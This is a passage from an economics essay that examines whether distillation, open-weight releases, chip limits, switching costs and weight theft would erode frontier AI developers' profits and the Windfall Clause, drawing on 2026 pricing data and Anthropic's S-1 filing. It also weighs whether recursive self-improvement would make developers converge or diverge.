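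K3 was not cheap to use, however. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 40% to 50% less than OpenAI charged for Sol, but K3 used about twice as many output tokens as the median model on the same tests. Running the full Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than with Sol and 57% less than with Fable 5, but 3.8 times as much as with xAI's slightly weaker Grok 4.5. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared, at less than half Sol's speed.

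Unlike DeepSeek, Moonshot did not claim that its training was unusually cheap. K3 looks more like the product of a competitor that spent heavily than an almost free copy. Distillation may have contributed, but *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that Chinese developers also do serious research, and that stopping distillation would slow their progress without halting it. Another possible reason Chinese companies need less money, according to Interconnects, is that they concentrate on catching up, while American companies spend heavily on finding the next big step.

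Leaders can also offer older abilities at a low price. When CAISI looked for an American model similar to DeepSeek V4 in ability and price, it found GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's flagship. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. By the time followers reach an ability, they may be competing with the leader's cheaper model as well as its best one.

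### Why developers publish their weights

Publishing a model's weights lets many more companies sell its answers. How far prices fall therefore depends on the developer's business decision about whether to publish, as well as on engineering.

According to Interconnects, Chinese developers first published their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, and free weights were the quickest way to get them. The Chinese government has since given its support, and Xi Jinping publicly committed the country's AI industry to open source in the week of K3's release. In Interconnects' view, officials want wide adoption first and profits later, as happened with cars and solar panels.

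Other companies publish a model to sell something else. Alibaba gives away many of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. By August 2026, other developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen models. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 but kept its flagship models closed.

In Xu and colleagues' model, how open a developer should be depends on how strongly experience ties customers to its AI. Openness includes documentation and tools as well as weights. If the tie is weak, the developer opens everything to encourage use, since it will lose the customer anyway. If the tie is stronger, the developer restricts openness, because public tools would also help the customer adapt a rival's model. If the tie is very strong, the developer can be more open again. The same company might therefore publish one model and withhold the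 next without changing its principles.

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, and the company released the weights of its Llama models through 2025. But in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and a paid service, without downloadable weights. Epoch AI reports that Meta has said it plans to offer open versions of its new models "eventually".

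Meta's decision not to publish Muse Spark's weights kept the gap between open and closed models wider. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index when the best closed models scored about 158 and GLM-5.1, one of the strongest open-weight models, scored 150. Publishing the weights would have immediately cut the gap from about eight points to three. The measured gap therefore depends partly on which models companies choose to release, and not only on what they can build.

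As a follower's models improve, it gives up more potential revenue by publishing their weights. So far this has not stopped the Chinese companies from publishing. Days after K3's release, Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, announced that it would publish the weights of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. But no company has yet had to decide whether to give away a model that could earn it a windfall. A company without government encouragement or another business that the release would support would have strong reasons to keep such a model closed.

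### Chips

Followers also need chips, and Chinese developers have trouble getting enough. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

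Chinese developers have partly got round this by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

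Less frequent releases would lengthen the average gap even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. If the frontier advances steadily, a follower whose models come out *L* months behind it and *D* months apart will be *L* + *D*/2 months behind on average. With *L* at three months, doubling *D* from six months to twelve raises the average from six months to nine. Other developers' releases would fill some of the time between Moonshot's, but the rule applies to Chinese competitors too.

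Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for training. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's release because demand exceeded its capacity. Interconnects points out that Chinese developers could previously devote more of their computing power to training because they had fewer users. This advantage shrinks as their sales grow.

Once a follower has published its model's weights, though, its own chip shortage no longer limits how much the model can be used, because cloud companies elsewhere can run it on their own chips. According to Cloutier and colleagues, one of these companies, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume that OpenAI sold through its service for software developers at the end of March. Export controls can therefore delay new open-weight models without doing much to raise the price of using those already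 released.

Having plenty of chips also doesn't guarantee that a company will catch up quickly. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and has far more computing power than Moonshot. Yet on December 3, 2026, Raschka found that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

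## Does a copy take the original's customers and profits?

A rival with an equal model hurts the original developer only if customers switch to it or use it to bargain for lower prices. But most customers buy a service in which the model's weights are only one part, and a rival that copies the weights still has to build or rent the rest.

### What customers pay for besides the weights

When a programmer asks a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code to fix a bug, software around the model selects files for the model, runs the tests, passes back the error messages and lets the model try again. Taboga attributes much of the quality of these products to this software. The weights file doesn't include the software or the other parts of the service, such as search systems that supply information newer than the model's training data, the computers that run the model, and promises about reliability,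 security and support.

Legal guarantees matter most to banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies. These buyers often need to know where a supplier keeps their data, audit how it handles that data, and be able to hold it liable. An anonymous leaker can't offer any of that. Some buyers also avoid Chinese developers because Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence. But an established cloud company that hosts a published model can sign the contract itself and keep the data away from the model's developer. Legal guarantees therefore protect the original developer much better against thieves than against open releases.

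Switching also costs money, because a business has to rewrite its instructions, reconnect its databases, set new access permissions and test everything again. Suppose it spends $1 million a year on the original model and would need $300,000 of engineers' time to move. A copy at a sixth of the price would save it about $830,000 a year, so it would recover the cost of moving in a little over four months. On one set of tests, Kimi K3 did the same work as GPT-5.6 Sol for 29% less. A rival with that price advantage would save the business $290,000 a year, so recovering the cost would take just over a year, and by then the original developer would probably have a better model.

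Large savings do persuade some customers to switch. Taboga mentions the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. PitchBook is more confident that customers will stay. Its note for investors, *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), estimates that Claude Code has 54% of the market for AI coding in large companies, and argues that switching costs outlast leads on benchmarks, which fade within a year or so.

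Share prices after K3's release fit the idea that these other assets protect a developer. From July 15 to 17, 2026, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that depend heavily on their models, fell 35% and 17%. Shares in Alibaba, which also has cloud and online shopping businesses, fell 0.7%. Futures linked to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had not yet sold shares to the public, fell 1.8% and 5.0%. Taboga warns that these futures may trade too thinly to be informative, and that company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected prices on those days.

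### Copying a model and running it

Moonshot's pause on new K3 subscriptions shows that limited computing capacity can hold back even a company with excellent weights. Demand came close to the limits of Moonshot's capacity within four days of the release, according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, linked the pause to China's difficulties in getting AI chips. Because the weights were not yet public, no other company could offer K3 to the customers Moonshot turned away.

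Many companies host published models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 27 companies running models for paying customers in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year. Most of them served open models, and more than 20 offered some of the same models.

Running a model also costs far less than developing one. The best figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. If the $2.4 billion covers the whole cost of serving customers, Anthropic's gross margin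 (the share of revenue left after that cost) was about 85%.

A copier whose running costs matched Anthropic's could charge about 85% less and still break even on each answer. Running costs therefore do little to protect the original developer's prices. The difficulty of getting enough chips does protect them, and the difficulty of getting chips cheaply may too. Even Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices in the third quarter, according to the research company Sacra. A newcomer without long contracts might have to buy most of its capacity that way.

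### How buyers chose in 2025

OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, gives the best public view of what buyers do when switching is easy. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, matched its daily figures on use and prices from May to September 2025 with the models' test scores. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. Open models' average score on the science test GPQA was 89.6% of the closed models' average, with both averages weighted by use.

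Published accounts of the price difference conflict because the study contains two figures. Over the whole period, open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones on average, or about a sixth. In the summer, open models averaged $0.23 per million tokens and closed models $1.86, a ratio of about an eighth. MIT Sloan's summary uses the summer figure, a price 87% lower. Taboga gives the summer dollar prices but describes closed models as six times as expensive, which is the ratio for the whole period.

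Some buyers paid more for a model that scored lower on tests. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% to 67%) and programming (52% to 46%) at about a tenth of the price, yet buyers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue calculated that average prices would have fallen by about 70% if buyers had switched from closed models to open ones wherever an open one was both better and cheaper. They estimated that this would have saved buyers across the whole market roughly $25 billion in 2025.

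How strongly this counts against the copying objection depends on why most buyers ignored a cheap substitute. They may have valued the closed developers' reliability, reputation and tools, in which case even an exact copy would have trouble winning them over. Or they may have found that the open models did worse on real work than on tests, as CAISI later found with DeepSeek V4. In that case the open models were not equal substitutes, and the study provides little evidence about how an exact copy would fare. Nagle and Yue could not separate these explanations.

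For exact copies, the closest evidence comes from open models that many companies host. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, and nearly all open models cost less than a dollar per million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, but they all charged the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it. Prices therefore depended less on the number of sellers than on whether one company controlled the weights, as we would expect if the copying objection is right.

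Even so, buyers did not choose among hosts of identical weights on price alone. Demirer and colleagues tracked day-to-day price changes among hosts of the same model and found that a host that cut its price by 1% gained only slightly more than 1% in use. In Bertrand's model, the cheapest host would have taken almost every customer. But hosts differ in speed and reliability, and buyers may respond more strongly over months than over days. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found an even weaker link, in which a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But it compared different models, and more expensive models are usually better, so its figure doesn't show how customers would react to a cheaper copy.

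Buyers switched much faster when a better model appeared. Demirer and colleagues found that the most used model on OpenRouter usually kept that position for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed ten months earlier. This is a reason to doubt PitchBook's confidence in switching costs, at least for customers of a marketplace built to make switching easy.

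The price of matching the best models of 2023 fell about a thousandfold, but the average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they kept moving to better models. Developers can therefore keep earning while their old models become nearly worthless, provided they have better ones to sell. Demand for the best models depends on the task, though. Programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones.

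### The shift to other models in 2026

By the summer of 2026, most traffic on OpenRouter had moved away from the leading American developers. Taboga estimated weekly use of the closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The last column is total use minus the use of those models.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four US developers | Their share | All other models |
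|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

The four developers' volume grew almost fortyfold in 18 months, so they did not lose business in absolute terms. Nearly all of the fall in their share came in the last six months, when use of their models almost tripled and use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold. DeepSeek's R1 had been available for a year before those six months and had hardly changed their share. The later shift may have happened more because open models became good enough for programming than because they were cheap.

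Token share is also a poor measure of spending share. If the other models still cost a sixth as much per token, the four developers would have received about two thirds of the spending with 23% of the tokens. If the others cost half as much, which is closer to K3's position against OpenAI's best model, the four would have received a little over a third. On either assumption, the leaders' share has fallen a long way from the 96% of spending that closed models took in 2025.

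OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimated that it handled between 0.3% and 1.06% of paid use in 2025, depending on the method. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably use open models more than most businesses do. Its data leave out chatbot subscriptions and large companies' direct contracts with developers, but also people who run open models on their own computers or buy directly from a host. By August 2026 one such host, Fireworks, was handling nearly five times OpenRouter's volume in the July week. The fall to 23% is therefore good evidence of a change in direction, but it does not measure the leaders' share of the world market.

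### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion for January to March 2026, $11.6 billion for the next three months and $16.8 billion for the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Over the same period, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot were selling models a few months behind the frontier at lower prices. Anthropic still kept a gross margin of about 85% in the first half of the year, which it could not have done if a near-copy were enough to push the leader's prices down to cost. One reason may be that the leaders and the followers mostly sell to different customers. Interconnects argues that closed developers have found buyers for the most valuable office work, while the market for open models will take far longer to develop.

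Much less of the money was left as profit. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the company's adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 at $1.62 billion, a margin of 10%. About 15 cents of each dollar of revenue went to serving customers, 60 cents to computing for research and 16 cents to other costs, which left about 10 cents. Research computing therefore took most of the money left after serving customers. Anthropic can't stop the research and keep the 60 cents, because followers would soon catch up with its newest model.

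Copying could therefore eliminate the profit without pushing prices close to cost. If Anthropic had charged 10% less in the first half of 2026 and sold the same amount, its adjusted operating income would have been almost zero. If the lower prices had raised use by 11%, enough to keep revenue level, that income would have fallen only by the cost of serving the extra use, about $270 million. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may have to cut its prices.

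The profit also depends on how one counts it. Adjusted operating income leaves out the shares that Anthropic gives its employees, which are a cost to its owners. By the ordinary measure, the company made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra. Its operations still brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, leaving about $3.45 billion after $482 million of capital spending.

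The company's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. These are mostly loans that investors can turn into shares, so they became more valuable as the company did, and under accounting rules the company records that increase as a loss. The Windfall Clause measures profit as income before income taxes, which would include this loss. A developer could therefore owe nothing in a year when its business prospered and its owners became much richer, so a contract would need to exclude such revaluations.

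Anthropic has also promised to buy far more computing than its current sales can pay for. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and up to $750 billion including leased chips, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Tully counts $630 billion and says that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of it. That $441 billion is more than six times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Williams concludes that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments.

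Anthropic's customers have committed to much less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years, which would make them harder for a copier to win but would also reduce its margin. Anthropic's own computing commitments give it capacity that its rivals may lack, but if copies took a large part of its sales, it would still have to pay for computers it no longer needed.

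Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 147% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when K3 came out. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to OpenAI's strong new model Astra, customers' dislike of several Claude models, and Anthropic's data retention terms, though seasonal effects may also have contributed. If that is right, Anthropic lost more ground to another expensive closed model than to cheap copies. A few quarters of accounts can't settle the question, especially since the big shift on OpenRouter had only just happened.

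OpenAI filed to go public on June 8, 2026, according to PitchBook. Nagle and Yue cite estimates that OpenAI's revenue was running at $12 billion a year in July 2025, and that about a fifth of it came from selling model access to software developers. The rest came mainly from finished products such as ChatGPT, which are harder to replace with a copied set of weights. Those estimates are more than a year old and do not show whether OpenAI makes a profit.

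### How far these profits are from a windfall

Goldstein and Salib put today's world economy at about $110 trillion. At that size, a signatory of the Windfall Clause would start paying when its annual profit passed $110 billion and would reach the 20% rate at $1.1 trillion. The table compares these thresholds with Anthropic's results, scaled up to a full year.

| | Annual amount | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|
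| Adjusted operating profit, at the third-quarter rate | $7.4 billion | 0.007% |
| Revenue left after serving customers, at the first-half rate | $28 billion | 0.025% |
| Total revenue, at the third-quarter rate | $67 billion | 0.06% |
| Profit at which the Clause starts to charge 1% | $110 billion | 0.1% |
| Profit at which the Clause starts to charge 20% | $1.1 trillion | 1% |

The first row uses the third-quarter margin of 11% that Mowshowitz cites. Anthropic would need about 15 times that profit to reach the lower mark, where it would start to owe money under the Clause, and about 150 times to reach the 1% mark. Even if it had no costs, its third-quarter revenue would be too small to trigger a payment. OpenAI's estimated revenue in July 2025 was about a ninth of the lower mark.

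If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter and its margin stayed at 11%, its profit would pass the $110 billion mark in about two years, when it would be selling about $1 trillion of AI a year. But Anthropic expects its growth to slow. To reach the 1% mark at the same margin, it would need sales of $10 trillion, or 9% of today's world economy.

With a higher margin, the first payment would come much sooner. If Anthropic could have stopped buying computing for research without losing customers, its first-half margin would have been about 70%, and at that margin annual sales of about $160 billion would be enough to trigger a payment. So the date of any payment depends heavily on how long a developer can maintain its prices after it stops improving its models, and cheap copies would shorten that time.

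Investors are betting that copying will not eliminate AI companies' profits. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Nobody who expected AI to become a cheap commodity that earns its makers no profit would have paid that much.

But a price of $1.75 trillion is consistent with profits well below 1% of GWP. At the 10% discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues used, it equals the value of a steady profit of $175 billion a year, which is about 24 times what Anthropic earns now and 0.16% of GWP. The Clause would take 1% of the $65 billion above its first threshold, or $650 million a year.

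## Would AI that improves itself make copies worthless or make all developers alike?

A profit of 1% of GWP would probably require AI far more capable than today's models. If developers build it by handing their research over to AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, the gaps and prices of 2026 may be a poor guide to what copying would do. Recursive self-improvement could leave every developer with equally good systems, which the copying objection requires. It could also put one developer so far ahead that a copy of its previous model would hardly matter.

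### How AI speeds up its own development

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which no system can yet do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, or where the gains soon run out. The broader sense is more useful here because even a partial speed-up could change a developer's lead.

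*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes AI self-improvement as a loop in which AI systems add to a developer's research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. If AI matched their best at today's running costs, one company's chips could do the work of at least several million researchers. Developers can use better software in their research immediately, but better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

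Several things slow the loop down. Ideas get harder to find, experiments use up computing power and data, and a single training run can take three months or more. Some tasks are also hard to automate. Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole process runs about 3.6 times as fast (1/(0.2 + 0.8/10)). Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast.

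### The case for convergence

A system that can do any intellectual job can replace any other system that can do the same, so general intelligence is by nature unusually close to a commodity. Developers' models differ today partly because their researchers have found different techniques. Once AI does the research, each developer's system will keep looking for better training methods and more efficient code until there is little left to gain. The resulting programs can replace one another if they are about equally good, even if they aren't identical.

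Leading developers also buy similar chips from the same few suppliers and train on much of the same public text. If their software were equally good, their systems would be equivalent. Their running costs would converge too, because the AI would also write the software that serves customers. Cheaper electricity or cooling would save only a little. Specialised models wouldn't set a developer apart, since any developer with a general system could have it build them. Even without theft or distillation, competition would then push prices down to cost.

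A developer might still profit in three ways. It might use even a short lead to gain lasting military, political or economic dominance, and charge monopoly prices long afterwards. It might hold a monopoly for three to six months and earn enough in that time to satisfy its investors. Or it might own private data, such as records of how millions of people use its products, which it could sell or use to train a specialised model that others can't match.

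A short monopoly could be very profitable for investors but do little for the public. Suppose a signatory of the Windfall Clause earned $500 billion from one in a single year, with the world economy at today's level of about $110 trillion. The firm would owe 1% of the $390 billion above the clause's first threshold, or $3.9 billion. Lasting dominance could oblige the firm to donate far more, but a company that powerful might be hard to hold to its promise.

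Convergence also takes time, and the argument includes no estimate of how long. If the slower developers need ten years to match the fastest one's software, the fastest could earn a windfall in each of those years.

### The case for divergence

Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap in ability between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Suppose a leader gains 2 points a month on some index of ability, and a rival follows the same path six months later, which puts it 12 points behind. If the leader's pace then doubles, and doubles again six months later, the gap grows to 24 points after six months and 48 after a year, though the rival is still six months behind.

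| Month | Leader's pace over the previous six months | Leader's score | Rival's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points a month | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 points a month | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| 12 | 8 points a month | 84 | 36 | 48 |

The rival stays six months behind throughout, but the gap in ability quadruples. On Epoch AI's index, about eight points separated GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, so a gap of 48 would be about six times as large. If the rival never found the first speed-up and kept gaining 2 points a month, its lag in time would grow too. By month 12 it would have 24 points, a level the leader had passed nine months earlier.

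The further the leading developer's model is ahead of older ones, the more the developer can charge, even if the older models are free to copy. In the earlier example, a job was worth $100 with an old model and $115 with a new one, so the developer could earn at most $15 per job. If the new model's work were worth $1,000, the developer could earn up to $900. Copies of the old model would still do the old work cheaply, so they would be worthless only for jobs they can't do.

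In the same example, however, the rival would have an equal model by month 18 if the leader stopped improving at month 12. Developers could therefore diverge and then converge. Whether there was a windfall would depend on how much the leader earned before the others caught up.

### Diminishing returns, chips and ideas

Ord starts from a standard equation in which *A* is a system's ability and the rate of progress depends on the ability already reached:

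d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>.

If *r* is 1, ability grows at a constant percentage rate. If *r* is above 1, that rate rises over time, and if *r* is below 1, it falls. The next table applies the equation to a leader and a rival that follows the same path six months behind. In each case the leader starts 1.5 times as able as the rival.

| *r* | Leader's ability relative to the rival's at the start | After 6 months | After 10 months |
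|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In proportional terms, then, a lead grows only if *r* is above 1. The convergence argument depends on returns diminishing at some point, and the divergence argument depends on them staying high long enough for the leader to profit. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for a related measure with the same threshold of 1. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed it. They warn that the data are limited and the models simplified.

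With *r* above 1, the equation predicts infinite ability at a finite date, which nobody expects. Ord argues that growth of this kind requires the time between generations of AI to shrink towards zero. A rival six months behind is two generations behind if each generation takes three months, and six generations behind if each takes one month. Once developers can't shorten a generation any further, the number of generations separating them from the rival stops growing. Ability may also level off near some upper limit, and the rival would then catch up.

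The weakest premise of the convergence argument, at least outside the small group of leading American companies, is that developers have equal chips. When AI does the research, chips determine how many researchers a developer has. In the version of the equation that Ord takes from economics, the rate of progress is proportional to *C*<sup>λ</sup>, where *C* is computing power and λ, at most 1, reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = ½, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would progress at 32% of the leader's speed from the same starting point. If the leader needed one year to reach the upper limit, the other developer would need a little over three, so the leader would have no equal for about two years.

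A limited supply of chips might also slow the leading developer. Chan and colleagues report that if research experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier training runs grow, better software alone can't produce explosive AI progress. They consider the evidence mixed, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments.

Developers could converge without sharing ideas, because each one's AI could rediscover them, but they would converge sooner if they shared. They would diverge only if the leader kept its best methods to itself for a while. Automated research might make this easier if fewer employees understood the methods, though someone could still steal the files containing them.

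### What developers and evaluators reported in 2026

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing for investors describes recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the core of its business plan, and in it the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails. This fits the divergence argument, since a company that closed the loop late might never catch up, but it fits convergence equally well, since every leading developer may have to automate its research just to keep up.

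Claude already does much of Anthropic's programming and a growing part of its research, according to the company's S-1 filing, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In November, Anthropic amended the filing to add that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, although no current model had crossed it, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前*. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR thinks the company has already crossed it. Sceptics suspect that such claims are salesmanship. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, quoted in Scientific American, complained that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

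The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely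 on its own.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated from METR's figures that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. METR's report was their most important single source, so their forecast is not independent support for it.

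METR also analysed the pretraining loss that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. AI may not have caused this acceleration. The blogger gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power almost at once.

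None of these findings shows that the leader is pulling away. METR studied one company, and OpenAI measured loss on its own code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a similar curve for Anthropic. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, so the two curves can't show whose finished models are better.

When METR included all developers' models, its estimate of the acceleration dropped from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that tests might have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation closer to convergence. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not double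 until late 2025, when it caught up. The second doubling did not build on the first, so the industry has not become four times as fast.

If nostalgebraist is right, the second doubling was largely the same advance reaching another company later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates the first acceleration to 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This is some evidence against a self-reinforcing lead, though it comes from a period when people still did most of the research.

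Whether developers appear to be diverging also depends on whether the gap is measured in months or in ability. Followers have stayed a roughly constant number of months behind, but if the frontier now moves twice as fast, the same delay means twice the gap in ability.

Developers could also converge by choosing to wait. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their AI well enough. If the leader waited at a limit, rivals would have time to catch up. This is partly why Anthropic is unwilling to slow down alone.

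### Keeping the best system in-house

A developer far ahead of its rivals might keep its best system private and use it to design drugs, trade on financial markets or run software businesses, selling only the results. Rivals would then have no answers to distil, and the system's work would have no market price for a cheaper copy to undercut.

Developers already use new systems internally before they sell them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are counted. The public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. If a leader uses a model for four months before release and a rival matches it three months after release, the rival is seven months behind, not three.

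Withholding a system makes commercial sense if the developer can earn more per hour of computing by using the system than by selling access to it. That becomes more likely as competition lowers the price of AI work, but only if the developer's system is much better than what everyone else can buy. Otherwise, other companies could use cheap AI to enter the same businesses.

A developer that stopped selling access would also lose the revenue that pays for its research. Anthropic could fund its research without that revenue for a time. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before its shares went on sale, enough for almost seven years of research computing at its early 2026 rate. But it has also committed to buying computing worth several times that sum.

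To reach the 1% mark in today's economy, the developer would have to make $1.1 trillion a year from its other businesses. No single drug or trading strategy earns close to that, so the developer would need to succeed in many industries at once, each with its own factories, regulators and established firms. Rivals could also easily imitate some of the results. They can analyse a new drug without seeing the AI that designed it, although a patent may stop them from selling a copy.

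A signatory of the Windfall Clause would still owe its share of these profits. Outsiders might find it hard to tell how much of the profit came from AI, but they wouldn't need to, because the 2020 proposal's threshold depends on total profit.

### Theft at a decisive moment

Keeping a system in-house prevents distillation but not theft, and the faster the leader advances, the more a thief gains. In the example above, a thief who steals the leader's model at month 12 and needs two months to get it running would start 16 points behind, because the leader keeps gaining 8 points a month. A rival that had continued on its own path would be 48 points behind. At the original pace of 2 points a month, the same theft would have reduced the gap from 12 points to 4.

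Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. If China got only the recipe, it would still have to train the model. If that took three months, the American company would gain another 24 points in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes such a theft. A fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps a powerful model, Agent-2, for its own research, and Chinese spies steal the weights early in 2027. The theft brings China close to the frontier, but OpenBrain soon builds a better model, and China has fewer chips to respond with. The story illustrates the difference between stealing a system and being able to keep improving it, though it is not evidence that any of this will happen. With a tenth of the leader's chips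 and λ = ½, a thief would start to fall behind again as soon as it had caught up.

A government with a stolen copy of the system could end the developer's chance of lasting dominance even if it never sold the system's answers, because a second power would have comparable AI. Chan and colleagues mention that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

Theft of a model's weights might hurt the developer's profits most near the end of rapid progress. A copy stolen while models are improving quickly soon goes out of date, but once ability levels off, a stolen copy stays as good as the developer's best model. If the thief then published it, anyone with enough chips could sell an equal service, and the developer would have no better model to release in response.

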